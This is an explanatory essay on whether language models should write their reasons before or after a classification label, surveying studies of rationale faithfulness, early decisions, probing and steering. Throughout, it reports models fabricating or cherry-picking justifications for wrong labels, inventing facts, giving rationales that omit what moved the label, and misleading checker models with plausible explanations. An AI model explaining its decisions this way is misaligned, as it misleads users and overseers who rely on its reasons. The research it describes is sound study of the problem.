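# Reasons before or after the label: output order in language-model classification

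## What are the two orders, and what does each ask of the model?

People often use large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as classifiers. They give the model a case (a loan application, a film review, a pair of sentences) and a short list of classes, and the model assigns one class, called the *label*. People who rely on the label usually want to know the reasons for it too, so they also ask for a *rationale*, in which the model gives its reasons in ordinary prose. The model writes the rationale before the label in the *explain-first* order and after it in the *decide-first* order.

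Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, trained neural networks in both orders, which they called PredictAndExplain and ExplainThenPredict. Later papers call them "predict-then-explain" (PE) and "explain-then-predict" (EP). Explaining first became common from 2022, when researchers found that models solved arithmetic and other multi-step problems better if they first wrote out the intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, credits that technique to Wei and colleagues and to Kojima and colleagues.

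### One case in both orders

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token from its context, which consists of the instructions, the case and the text it has already written. It then picks a token, either at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or by always taking the most probable one (*greedy decoding*). Either way, each token can depend only on the text before it.

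Take a sentence pair from the e-SNLI dataset. The first sentence, the premise, is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick." The second, the hypothesis, is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The right label is *entailment* if the premise establishes the hypothesis, *contradiction* if the premise rules it out, and *neutral* if it does neither. Here it is contradiction, and the human annotator's reason was that holding a stick involves using one's hands. A model that reasons the same way might produce these outputs:

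| | Explain-first | Decide-first |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Explain how the second sentence relates to the first. Then write entailment, neutral or contradiction. | Write entailment, neutral or contradiction. Then explain how the second sentence relates to the first. |
| Output | Holding a stick takes a hand, so the adult is not empty-handed. Contradiction. | Contradiction. Holding a stick takes a hand, so the adult is not empty-handed. |

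The two outputs contain the same words, but the model wrote "Contradiction" with different text in its context. In the decide-first order, the context held only the instruction and the two sentences. In the explain-first order, it also held the remark about the hand.

Write *x* for the case, *e* for the rationale and *y* for the label. Each order splits the probability of the whole output into two factors, in the sequence in which the model writes them:

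Explain-first: p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)

Decide-first: p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)

In the decide-first line, the factor for the label does not contain *e*, so the rationale cannot influence the label. Suppose the model outputs "contradiction" and then, halfway through its rationale, gives a strong reason for "neutral". The label "contradiction" is already in the output by then.

In the explain-first line, the label's factor contains *e*, so the rationale can influence the label but need not. Suppose, using invented figures, that in eight runs out of ten the model writes about the occupied hand and then gives "contradiction" with probability 0.95. In the other two, it writes that people can put sticks down and then gives "contradiction" with probability 0.40. The overall probability of "contradiction" is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.84, but the probability in any one run depends heavily on which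 rationale the model wrote. Now suppose instead that "contradiction" follows with probability 0.84 whichever rationale comes first. The overall probability is the same, but the rationale makes no difference to the label. A reader could not tell these two models apart from a single output.

### Two prompts, two classifiers

By the product rule, both lines express the same joint probability of *e* and *y*, so a reader may wonder why the order should matter.

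The order matters because the two lines don't describe one fixed joint distribution. The model computes every factor from its context, which includes the instruction, and the two orders come with different instructions. Nothing in the way a model generates text forces the two sets of probabilities to agree. In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) conclude that one model must be treated as two different models under explain-first and decide-first prompts, and that the explanations from one are not comparable with those from the other.

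Their own results show that small changes to a prompt can change the label. They had ChatGPT, with greedy decoding, judge 100 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Accuracy was 92% when the prompt requested only a label and a confidence score. It fell to 88% with a decide-first prompt that requested an importance score for each word as the explanation, so at least four sentences changed label. When the decide-first prompt requested a short list of key words instead of the scores, accuracy was 83%. The model wrote its label before any explanation in all three set-ups, so the explanation cannot have caused the difference, but the instruction to give one afterwards may have.

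The comparison is not clean because the decide-first prompt also told the model not to worry whether the sentence made sense, while the label-only prompt did not. A hundred sentences are also too few to rank the prompts, but they are enough to show that changing the prompt can change the labels on the same cases. The test covered only one 2023 model and one easy task. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) have since run both orders on dozens of open models. They found that the label probabilities differed between the orders, and that models tended to be more confident in the label when the explanation came first.

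So the two orders may give different labels to the same case. A rationale also applies only to the label from the prompt that produced it. If a team takes its labels from a decide-first prompt and its reasons from an explain-first prompt, the reasons are for the explain-first prompt's labels, not the ones the team is using.

### Variants of each order

The simplest arrangement puts the label and the explanation in one output, as in the table above. *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?* (2021) describes a trained version, in which two copies of GPT-2, an early language model, learned from e-SNLI texts with a marker at the start of each part. The texts for one copy put the label first and the texts for the other put the explanation first, which produced two classifiers with different weights.

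A developer can also split the work into two calls to the model. For decide-first, the first call asks only for a label, and the second provides the case and that label and asks for reasons. This removes the side effect that may have appeared in the ChatGPT figures, because the first prompt doesn't mention an explanation.

When explain-first classification is split into two calls, the second call can receive both the case and the rationale, or only the rationale. Camburu and colleagues took the stricter option. One network wrote an explanation of the sentence pair, and a separately trained network assigned the label from that explanation alone, which replaces p(y | x, e) with p(y | e).

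The drawback is that an explanation can fit more than one label. "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park". Camburu and colleagues argue that such explanations are rare in their data, and a network that read only the explanation recovered the right label 96.83% of the time, which supports their design. But if the wording of an explanation reveals the label this reliably, the model may do much of the classifying while it writes the explanation, before it reaches the label.

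*Reasoning-trained models* add another layer. Developers train these models, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer. That text is the *reasoning trace*, and users often see only a summary of it or nothing. The answer comes after the trace and may contain a label and a rationale of its own, in either order; the rationale that the user reads there is the *visible explanation*. With *r* for the trace and the label placed first in the answer, the model writes in this sequence:

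p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) · p(e | x, r, y)

To the user this looks like decide-first, but the model writes a long reasoning trace before the label. The trace and the visible explanation can also differ greatly. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that traces from the Qwen 3 family of open models averaged 722 words, while the visible explanations averaged 135.

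### What there is to compare

*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which the label is correct, regardless of the rationale. In one e-SNLI example, the premise has three firefighters coming out of a subway station, and the hypothesis has them putting out a fire inside one. The correct label is neutral. One of Camburu and colleagues' explain-first networks generated a rationale saying that the firefighters may not be putting out a fire there, then predicted neutral. Their decide-first network predicted contradiction. A second explain-first network also predicted neutral, after a sentence about firemen who "are putting out of a subway station". Camburu and colleagues gave that rationale a score of zero, but the case still counts as correct when accuracy is calculated.

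*Explanatory faithfulness* is how well a rationale describes the factors that actually produced the label. It is not the same as being right. Ambsdorf (2022), in *Benchmarking Faithfulness*, stresses that an explanation can be objectively correct and still unfaithful, if the model reached the same conclusion by another route. Siegel and colleagues test for this by inserting a single word into the case and running the model again. In one example the hypothesis was that a teacher is trying to have her class enjoy a field trip, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct labelled it neutral. With "exultantly" inserted before "enjoy", the label became contradiction, and the new rationale mentioned exultant enjoyment. On this test the rationale is faithful. In another example a man is sweeping the ground beside someone entering a building, and the hypothesis is that he is outdoors. The model gave "neutral" a probability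 of 99.8%. Once the building had become "greyish", it gave "entailment" 93.8%, and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. The rationale leaves out the word that moved the label. (Passing such a test proves less than failing it, since a model that copied out the whole case as its rationale would always mention the inserted word.)

*Plausibility* is how convincing a rationale is to a human reader, and the remark about sweeping is highly plausible. Another rationale, from one of Camburu and colleagues' networks, is not. The network correctly labelled a pair about a doctor reading manuals and a man eating a sandwich as a contradiction, but its rationale was that nobody can look at "a medical and a book at the same time". Readers can at least see that such a rationale is suspect, so a case that Mayne and colleagues report from GPT-5.2, a 2025 OpenAI model, is more worrying.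 In a driving dilemma, going straight would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model chose to go straight, and its rationale was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable, but a reader who used it to predict the second choice would have been wrong.

*Causal dependence* is whether the label would change if the text written before it changed. In the stick example, one could test this by replacing the model's rationale with "The adult may have put the stick down before walking away" and letting the model write the label from there. If the label changes to neutral, it depends on the rationale; if it is still "contradiction", the test shows no dependence, at least under this change. In the decide-first order, the label can't depend on the rationale, because the model writes the whole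 rationale after the label. As Siegel and colleagues point out, such a rationale may still have explanatory faithfulness, meaning that it accurately describes what produced the label. Conversely, an explain-first rationale may determine the label without revealing why the model wrote that rationale, for instance because a stray word like "greyish" influenced the model from the start.

*Stability* is how far the label and the rationale stay the same when the model runs on the same case again. With greedy decoding, a second run should in principle reproduce the first, so stability matters mostly with sampling. Suppose the model labels the stick pair five times. If it answers "contradiction" and cites the occupied hand every time, both parts are stable. If it answers "contradiction" every time but twice gives the rationale that someone holding a stick must be standing still, only the label is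 stable. Mayne and colleagues ran two open models repeatedly on the same questions and found that some answers changed between runs. A fully faithful rationale in such a case would include the fact that the answer could have been different, but they report never seeing one that did.

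## When the reasons come first, has the model already decided?

In the explain-first order, the rationale can influence the label, but it may not. A language model processes the whole case before it writes its first word. It turns each token into *activations*, long lists of numbers recomputed layer by layer, and computes each new token from the activations of the text so far. After the model reads the two sentences about the adult with the stick, its activations may already favour "contradiction" so strongly that it would give that label if it had to answer at once. In that case, the rationale will probably favour "contradiction" too, because the model writes it from the same activations.

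Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call reasoning "post-hoc" if the model produces it when the conclusion is already certain. They point out that reasoning may come before the answer without causing it.

If a model leans towards "contradiction" before it writes its rationale, the rationale may have no effect on the label. Or the early leaning may tilt the rationale towards "contradiction", and the model may then take the label from the rationale. The early leaning would predict the label in both cases. To tell them apart, one would have to swap in a contrary rationale and see whether the label changes, as in the test of causal dependence on the stick pair.

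Researchers test for early decisions by stopping the rationale partway, by looking for the label in the activations before the rationale starts, and by changing the rationale's text.

### Stopping the rationale partway

In *forced answering*, the researcher cuts the text off at some point and makes the model answer from what it has written so far. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence of the reasoning traces of four Qwen3 models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, all trained to reason. After each sentence they inserted the marker that closes the trace and the opening characters of an answer, so that the model had to continue with the answer. They also did this with an empty trace to find out what the model would answer without reasoning. Each case gives a series of answers A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, and the answer has settled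 once the series stops changing.

For Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the models, they report that the answer changed in only 32% of cases, and that the model wrote 760 more tokens on average after the last change. The 32% appears to leave out answers that changed for a sentence or two and then changed back. It also averages over four very different tasks. The table gives the share of cases in which the answer never changed at all, even briefly:

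| Task | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-OSS-20B (high reasoning setting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a tool from a list | 97.7% | 99.0% | 87.3% |
| Answer a four-option question | 58.6% | 67.9% | 56.1% |
| Write a search query | 53.5% | 60.1% | 74.7% |
| Give a numerical answer to a maths problem | 19.4% | 31.2% | 9.9% |

"Decide early" describes tool selection well and mathematics badly. The title's other half, "explain later", is more accurate. Even on the maths problems, about 43% of Qwen3-4B's trace came after the last change of answer. Datta and colleagues trained a small classifier to detect when the answer had settled. Stopping there saved about 500 tokens per case on Qwen3-4B and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. But accuracy depended heavily on the text before that point. When they removed almost all the reasoning, Qwen3-4B lost about 15 points on the four-option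 questions and 60 on the maths problems, and Qwen3-8B lost about 24 and 60.

Forced answering makes a model pick an answer even when it has no basis for one. A random guess will match the model's final answer a quarter of the time with four options and half the time in a two-label classification task, so some of the "unchanged" answers may match only by chance.

The method also records only which answer is ahead, not by how much. If a model's probability for "contradiction" rises from 0.55 to 0.99 as it reasons, the answer stays the same even though the reasoning has made a nearly undecided model almost certain. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases by tracking the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step, on multiple-choice tests of common sense, analytical reasoning and science. The final answer differed from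 the initial one in 25% of cases for ordinary chat models and 24% for reasoning-trained models. In QwQ-32B, one of the reasoning-trained models, the probability often moved noticeably even when the answer stayed the same. In Qwen3-32B it was mostly flat, except on graduate-level science questions.

The same study included a third group, *distilled* models, which developers train to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning. These models changed their answers in 65% of cases. They started out much less certain than the others, and the probability of their final answer often jumped only at the last step. How early a model decides therefore depends on its training as well as the task.

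### Looking for the label before the first word

A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to find out what information they contain. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, used probes to predict a model's label before it had written any reasoning. They studied five small chat models, two from Google's Gemma 2 family and three from Qwen 2.5, on four tasks with two possible labels:

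- *Anachronisms*: does a sentence contain something from the wrong period, such as an iPhone at the battle of Iwo Jima?
- *Social Chemistry*: is an action, such as "telling on people", appropriate?
- *Sports Understanding*: is a sentence about an athlete plausible?
- *Logical Deduction*: is a statement about the order of three objects right, given two facts about them?

Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and Cox and colleagues recorded the activations at the colon. Over 500 training cases, they averaged the activations of the cases that the model went on to label "yes", did the same for "no", and took the difference:

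w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

This *w* is a direction in the space of activations. The probe scores a new case by how closely the model's activations point along *w*, and a high score predicts "yes". The probe predicts the label the model will give, whether or not that label is correct.

Cox and colleagues report the result as AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Across the five models, AUC was between 0.99 and 1.00 on Anachronisms and Social Chemistry, between 0.81 and 0.96 on Sports Understanding, and between 0.69 and 0.88 on Logical Deduction. On the first two tasks, the probe could predict the label almost perfectly before the model wrote any reasoning.

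The low figures for Logical Deduction would make sense if the models worked out the answer in the text. But a probe can also fail because it is too simple to find an answer that the activations already contain. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to read the final answers of two large reasoning-trained models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from partial traces. Probes that used a single token did hardly better than chance, but probes that combined the activations of many tokens succeeded.

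A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the label, but the model might never use that information. Cox and colleagues therefore also *steered* the models. While a model wrote its reasoning and its answer, they added a multiple of *w* to the activations at every token, to push a correct "no" towards "yes" or the reverse. As a control, they added a vector of the same size in a random direction.

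Pushing along *w* flipped more labels than pushing in a random direction. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, another version of the work, gives the flip rate in its abstract as over 50%. That figure means little without the random control, because a model whose reasoning has broken down and that guesses between two labels will also flip half of them. Strong random pushes flipped about half. The gap between pushes along *w* and random pushes was widest in the largest Gemma and Qwen models, which resisted random pushes better.

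What the steered models wrote is perhaps the most striking part. One of them, on a sports question, stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. Another had to judge the statement that limes are the cheapest fruit on a stand. It correctly wrote that limes are the cheapest, then answered that the statement was implausible. Cox and colleagues call an invented premise *confabulation* and a conclusion that the premises don't support *non-entailment*. Often the text had both faults. In a random sample of 200 steered outputs, GPT-5-mini, which acted as judge, found both in 108, only a false premise in 47 and only a bad inference in 40. (When it judged the same outputs again, it agreed with itself 81.5% of the time.)

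The Messi example has two possible explanations. The model may have made up evidence for a label it had already chosen, or steering may have changed which facts it wrote down, and the model then based its label on those facts in the normal way. Cox and colleagues reply to the second explanation with cases like the limes, where the label flipped although the text still supported the old one, so the text can't explain the change. This would be a good reply if they had stopped steering before the label, but they continued, and as they acknowledge, steering may have affected the label token directly. So the experiment shows that the direction *w* can influence the label, but not whether it does so through an early decision.

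The evidence is also less clear for reasoning-trained models. When Cox and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, the probe did well only on Anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect on any task. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Rajeswar and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for the choice of whether to call a tool. A probe could sometimes predict that choice before the first token of the reasoning trace, and steering reversed it in many cases. Perhaps the difference has more to do with the type of choice than with the models, since tool selection was also the task on which Datta and colleagues saw the answer change least.

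### Changing the text

The most direct way to test whether the rationale affects the label is to edit the rationale and see whether the label changes. Lanham and colleagues did this in 2023 with a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight multiple-choice tasks. The model's chains of thought were short by today's standards, mostly three to six sentences.

They first cut the text off after each sentence, a procedure that Datta and colleagues later adapted. The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, compared with more than 60% on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems.

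Lanham and colleagues then inserted mistakes into the model's reasoning. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. They had another model change the 24% to 20%, then let the original model continue from there. It calculated 6% and, since 6% was not among the options, chose 4.67%. The tasks ranked in nearly the same order as before, with algebra the most sensitive to mistakes and easy science the least.

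Two further edits tested whether something other than the content of the reasoning was helping. Rewording the reasoning barely changed accuracy, which counts against a hidden signal in the choice of words. Replacing it with a row of dots brought no gain over answering directly, so the extra computation from a longer text could not explain the benefit.

Model size also mattered. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model relies less on the chain of thought because it can often answer confidently without it. Boppana and colleagues have since found a similar pattern in the DeepSeek-R1 family. On general-knowledge questions, their probes could predict the answer near the start of the full model's reasoning trace, but only much later in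 the trace of its smallest distilled version.

Cox and colleagues ran a new version of the editing tests on their five models. For each model and task they took 50 cases that the model had labelled correctly. In one test they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In the other, GPT-5 made small changes to it so that it implied the opposite label. The table gives the range across the five models, next to the probe results and the effect of reasoning on accuracy:

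| Task | Probe AUC | Accuracy gain from reasoning first (points) | Labels changed by removing the reasoning | Labels changed by wrong reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | −10 to +12 | 2 to 14% | 52 to 78% |
| Social Chemistry | 0.99 to 1.00 | −1 to +3 | 0 to 2% | 10 to 38% |
| Sports Understanding | 0.81 to 0.96 | +7 to +11 | 10 to 52% | 16 to 54% |
| Logical Deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | 0 to +24 | 0 to 20% | 18 to 40% |

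With 50 cases per cell, a single label changes the result by two percentage points, so small differences aren't meaningful. The Logical Deduction row is also a little odd, because if the models work out these answers in the text, removing the text should change more than 20% of them. One possible reason is that this test kept the reasoning in the prompt's worked examples, while the accuracy comparison without reasoning removed it.

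The edited reasoning was not allowed to state the label it implied, which is an important precaution. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) describes a test on maths problems that kept every step of the solution correct and changed only the last sentence, to give a wrong answer. Mistral-7B then gave the wrong answer 98% of the time, and Qwen3-14B 48% of the time. An editing test that changes the closing verdict along with the reasons may therefore measure only how readily a model copies a stated answer. This mistake is easy to make in classification because rationales often end with something like "so this is a contradiction".

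The position of an edit also matters. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) summarises a study by von Recum and colleagues, who tried seven kinds of intervention on open reasoning-trained models and found that early interventions did more damage than late ones. This is evidence against the idea that these models ignore their traces.

### Does a predictable label mean that the reasons are idle?

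Anachronisms is the clearest case, because the models mostly didn't need the reasoning to answer but often followed it when it pointed to a different label. The probe could predict the label almost perfectly in advance, and removing the reasoning changed at most 14% of labels. But wrong reasoning overturned the label in more than half the cases for every model.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common test of faithfulness that goes back to Lanham and colleagues. The test replaces the chain of thought with three dots and counts it as unfaithful if the answer stays the same. Nearly all the Anachronisms rationales are unfaithful by this rule, but the test shows only that the model can reach the same label without the text. The model may have two ways of reaching the label, one that uses the text and one that doesn't, and removing the text won't change the answer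 if both give the same label.

The rule also conflates whether the answer depends on the reasoning with whether the reasoning faithfully explains the answer. Lanham and colleagues themselves warn that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. Reasoning can also affect the answer without faithfully explaining it. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that, in some distilled models, reasoning that didn't mention a planted hint could still steer the model towards the hinted answer.

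However, the Anachronisms result is also limited, because the wrong rationales were edited by GPT-5 and the models might never have written them. If an early leaning towards one label nearly always produces a rationale for that label, the model's ability to follow a contrary rationale would rarely matter in everyday use. Someone who chose explain-first hoping that writing out the reasons would correct a bad first impression would then be not much better off than with a model that ignores its rationale.

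The practical question is how often a model's written reasoning changes its answer, in either direction. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) reports that in about 2 to 4% of the maths solutions from small models, an answer that was correct early on became wrong by the end.

### Which tasks need the text, and where classification falls

The reasoning text changes the answer most often when the model has to work out intermediate results, as in algebra or multi-step science questions. Boppana and colleagues tested how well a probe could predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from part of the trace, and how well another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could identify from reading the same part what answer R1 had reached. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before Gemini was. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,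 both began near chance and improved together, as expected if R1 was still working out the answer. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond was in the same direction but weaker.

A chain of thought can change a model's answer without improving it. In the 2023 experiments, the chain of thought changed more answers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, than on any other task except algebra, but accuracy rose by only one point. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most natural continuation of a passage, accuracy fell by nearly five.

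Much everyday text classification seems close to recall. Of the tasks above, Social Chemistry most resembles everyday classification: the model reads a short description and judges which of two classes it belongs to. The probe was almost perfect on this task, removing the reasoning changed at most one label in 50, and reasoning first made little difference to accuracy. Tool selection is similar, since matching a request to one item on a fixed list is much like sending a customer's message to the right department, and the first answer nearly always stayed the same there too. If the model settles on most labels this early, it is less surprising that Siegel and colleagues found no gain in faithfulness from explaining first across 75 models.

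This is an extrapolation, though. The Social Chemistry cases are only a few words long, and the models that labelled them had at most nine billion parameters. A model could behave differently when judging a long document against a written policy. Suppose a lender refuses any applicant whose monthly debts exceed 40% of income, and an application lists six debts in three currencies. The output is only "approve" or "refuse", but the model has to convert, add and divide to reach it, which makes the task more like the algebra problems. Logical Deduction also has only two labels, and Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on it rose from 65% to 90% when the model reasoned first.

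## Will a model defend a label it has already given?

In the decide-first order, the label is already in the context when the model writes its rationale. This is harmless if the label is right, but if it is wrong, the model must either justify it or contradict it. An explain-first model may also lean towards a wrong label early on, but it has not yet written a label that it would have to contradict.

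Take again the lender that refuses anyone whose monthly debts exceed 40% of income. An applicant earns €3,000 a month and pays €450 for a car, €300 for a student loan and €550 on credit cards. She has worked for the same employer for six years and has never missed a payment. Her debts come to €1,300, or 43% of her income, so the right label is "refuse", but the model writes "approve". It might continue in any of these ways:

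| Explanation | What the model writes after "Approve" |
|---|---|
| Fabricated | Her debts come to €1,100 a month, which is 37% of her income and under the limit. |
| Selective | She has worked for the same employer for six years and has never missed a payment. |
| Retracting | Her debts are €450, €300 and €550, which makes €1,300, or 43% of her income. That is over the limit, so the label should be "refuse". |

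Anyone who adds up the debts can catch the fabricated explanation. The selective explanation is harder to catch because every statement in it is true, so a reader has to notice that it leaves out the debts. The explanation that retracts the label is the most useful, but software that reads only the first word will still record "approve".

A false reason can have a cause other than the label. The model might have added up the debts wrongly whether it gave its reason before or after the label. To show that the label caused the error, one has to show that the model gets the sum right when it hasn't already given a label.

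### False facts that the model can recognise

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, ran this kind of check on ChatGPT and GPT-4. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions:

- *Primes*: is a given number between 1,000 and 20,000 prime? (The answer was always yes.)
- *Senators*: did any US senator both represent a given state and attend a given college? (Always no.)
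- *Flights*: given a list of 12 one-way flights, is there a route from one city to another? (Always no.)

A wrong answer to any of these questions needs a false claim to support it, such as an incorrect factorization of a prime number. The prompt didn't specify an order, but ChatGPT began with "yes" or "no" 98% of the time and GPT-4 96% of the time, so both usually gave the answer before any reasoning. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 83%, and both gave a justification for every wrong answer. For example, one GPT-4 response was that 10733 is not prime because it factors into 3 × 3577.

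Zhang and colleagues then started a new session and asked the same model about the false claim alone. When they asked whether 10733 is divisible by 3, GPT-4 correctly said no. Across the three sets, ChatGPT rejected an average of 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call these claims *snowballed hallucinations*, and suggest that models produce them for consistency with the answer they have already written.

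The averages combine tasks with very different results. ChatGPT recognised 97% of its invented flight routes but only 37% of its false factors, so it may often have been unable to detect its errors on the primes. The check can also slightly overstate recognition, because the correct response to a false claim is always "no", and a model biased towards "no" would appear to recognise errors it hadn't detected. Zhang and colleagues also chose questions that they expected a model to be unable to answer in a single step, which makes wrong first answers far more common than in most classification.

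Asking the models to think step by step first cut the error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But in 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors, the text still contained a false claim that GPT-4 could reject when asked about it separately. An early mistake in the reasoning can therefore also lead to further errors, even when no label comes before it.

These models are old, but newer ones can still invent support for a wrong answer. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) describes a test in which a document supplied the wrong answer. When the document placed The Hague in Douglas County, Llama 4 Maverick, a 2025 model from Meta, wrote that it had found a village of that name in Nebraska. No such village exists. Llama claimed this kind of independent knowledge in 15% of the cases where it followed the document, or about 9% after a correction for misclassified cases. The other models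 did so much less. Llama made these claims in its chain of thought, so a wrong answer can lead a model to invent support wherever that answer appears in the context.

### True facts that favour the label

Selective use of evidence is harder to measure, since each statement is accurate. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) addresses this by having a model list the evidence for and against a claim before it gives a verdict. The test examines cases where the model gave a one-sided verdict on a claim with conflicting evidence. For two open-weight models, the model's own list included evidence against its verdict in 27 of 58 such cases and 13 of 37. The share was higher for the other models.

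The list came before the verdict here, so one-sided judgement can also occur when the model decides last. A reader of the list can at least see the opposing evidence, whereas a decide-first prompt that asks only for reasons supporting the label gives the model no reason to mention such evidence.

A convincing defence can also mislead a second model that checks the first one's work. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports on 14 models that judged whether answers were correct. The judges accepted wrong answers they had previously called "definitely incorrect" 36 to 39% of the time when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10% when the explanation offered no real support. Teams that use a second model as a checker may therefore get better results by showing it the case and the label without the rationale.

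### Planting a label that the model did not choose

Researchers can also put a label in the context themselves and ask the model to explain it. The model didn't choose that label, so any reasons it gives cannot be its reasons for choosing it.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 15 models choose the better of two chatbot responses and justify the choice. Wu then calmly told each model that it had preferred the other response and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 first praised response B for steering the discussion towards practical steps and called A repetitive. When told it had chosen A, it called A focused and clear and B a confusing tangent.

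In another version, the models gave a label without reasons in the first turn. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, although its original label was still in the conversation. Three other models also became significantly more likely to accept the claim, while six still almost never did. This version is close to a decide-first set-up with two calls. If someone overrides a label before the second call, some models will write reasons for the new label as though they had chosen it.

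Wu also reports that models accepted the false claim more often when their original preference was weak. But Wu counted a preference as weak if it disagreed with the human annotators' choice, which is an odd measure of strength. In some of those cases, the model may have been correcting a poor first choice.

The models kept their choice much less often when Wu stated it correctly but said that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider. Across 13 models, the median rate of switching was 91%. So models that detected a false report of their choice would still abandon that choice under mild pressure.

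People also defend choices they never made. In a parallel experiment, Wu secretly swapped responses chosen by 50 participants, who failed to notice 91% of the swaps. However, the participants saw only the swapped response when they wrote their reasons, whereas the models had the whole conversation in context.

A researcher can also write a wrong answer directly into the model's own turn, so that it appears to be the model's output. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, did this with 14 open models without reasoning training, and compared the results with the same error in the user's message. Some of the errors were as simple as 1 + 1 = 3. Tsui defines the *blind spot* as

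1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's turn) / (accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

The blind spot is the relative drop in a model's success rate when the error is its own instead of the user's. A model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average in Tsui's tests was 64.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) had a blind spot of 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the average blind spot by 89%, which suggests that the models were able to correct these errors but didn't begin to do so without a prompt. Reasoning-trained models often have a smaller blind spot or none, although *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B still missed many errors in its own text when it reasoned.

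Planted errors probably exaggerate the problem, since many are mistakes that the model would never make. When Tsui took errors that models had made and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4 to 11% of them. Zhang and colleagues found much higher rates, perhaps because they pointed the model to one specific claim, whereas Tsui left it to find the error.

More recent models sometimes recognise planted text. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on low-stakes preference questions, using planted text that argued against the model's usual preference. When asked, the model identified the text as planted in 9 to 35% of cases. It also often returned to its usual preference without remarking on the text.

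*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep an earlier answer when it could see that the answer was its own. When told the answer came from another model, it changed the answer in 33% of cases, about as often as when it couldn't see the answer. A team that uses two calls could try attributing the label to another reviewer in the second call to make the model more likely to object.

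### Does the model have access to its original decision?

When a model explains why it chose a planted label, it is making up the reasons, because it didn't choose the label. A fluent, specific rationale is therefore no evidence that the model has access to its decision, since it can write one when it made no decision. This doesn't prove that the model also makes up its reasons for labels it did choose.

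When a label is sampled, the rationale may also imply a firmer decision than the model made. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026), researchers told a model to choose secretly among ten options. When they asked for the choice, repeated runs gave answers spread across all ten, so the model had not settled on one. Once the researchers put a sampled option in the conversation, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of runs. If the loan classifier gives "approve" a probability of 0.55 and "refuse" 0.45, chance decides which label comes out, and the model will probably write reasons for that label without mentioning that the two labels were almost equally likely.

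A model can also invent a cause for its own behaviour. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes planting reasoning that led a model to leave Einstein out of an answer about the twentieth century, although it normally included him about 99% of the time. One explanation the model fabricated was that he had done most of his work before the twentieth century.

There is some evidence, though, that models have real access to their earlier internal states. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers made Claude models give an out-of-place response, the word "bread". The models normally disowned it as an accident, but they accepted it as intended when the researchers also added a pattern for "bread" to the activations from before the response. The models seem to have checked the response against those activations rather than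 just making up an explanation. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and the paper cautions that the mechanism may be shallow and narrow.

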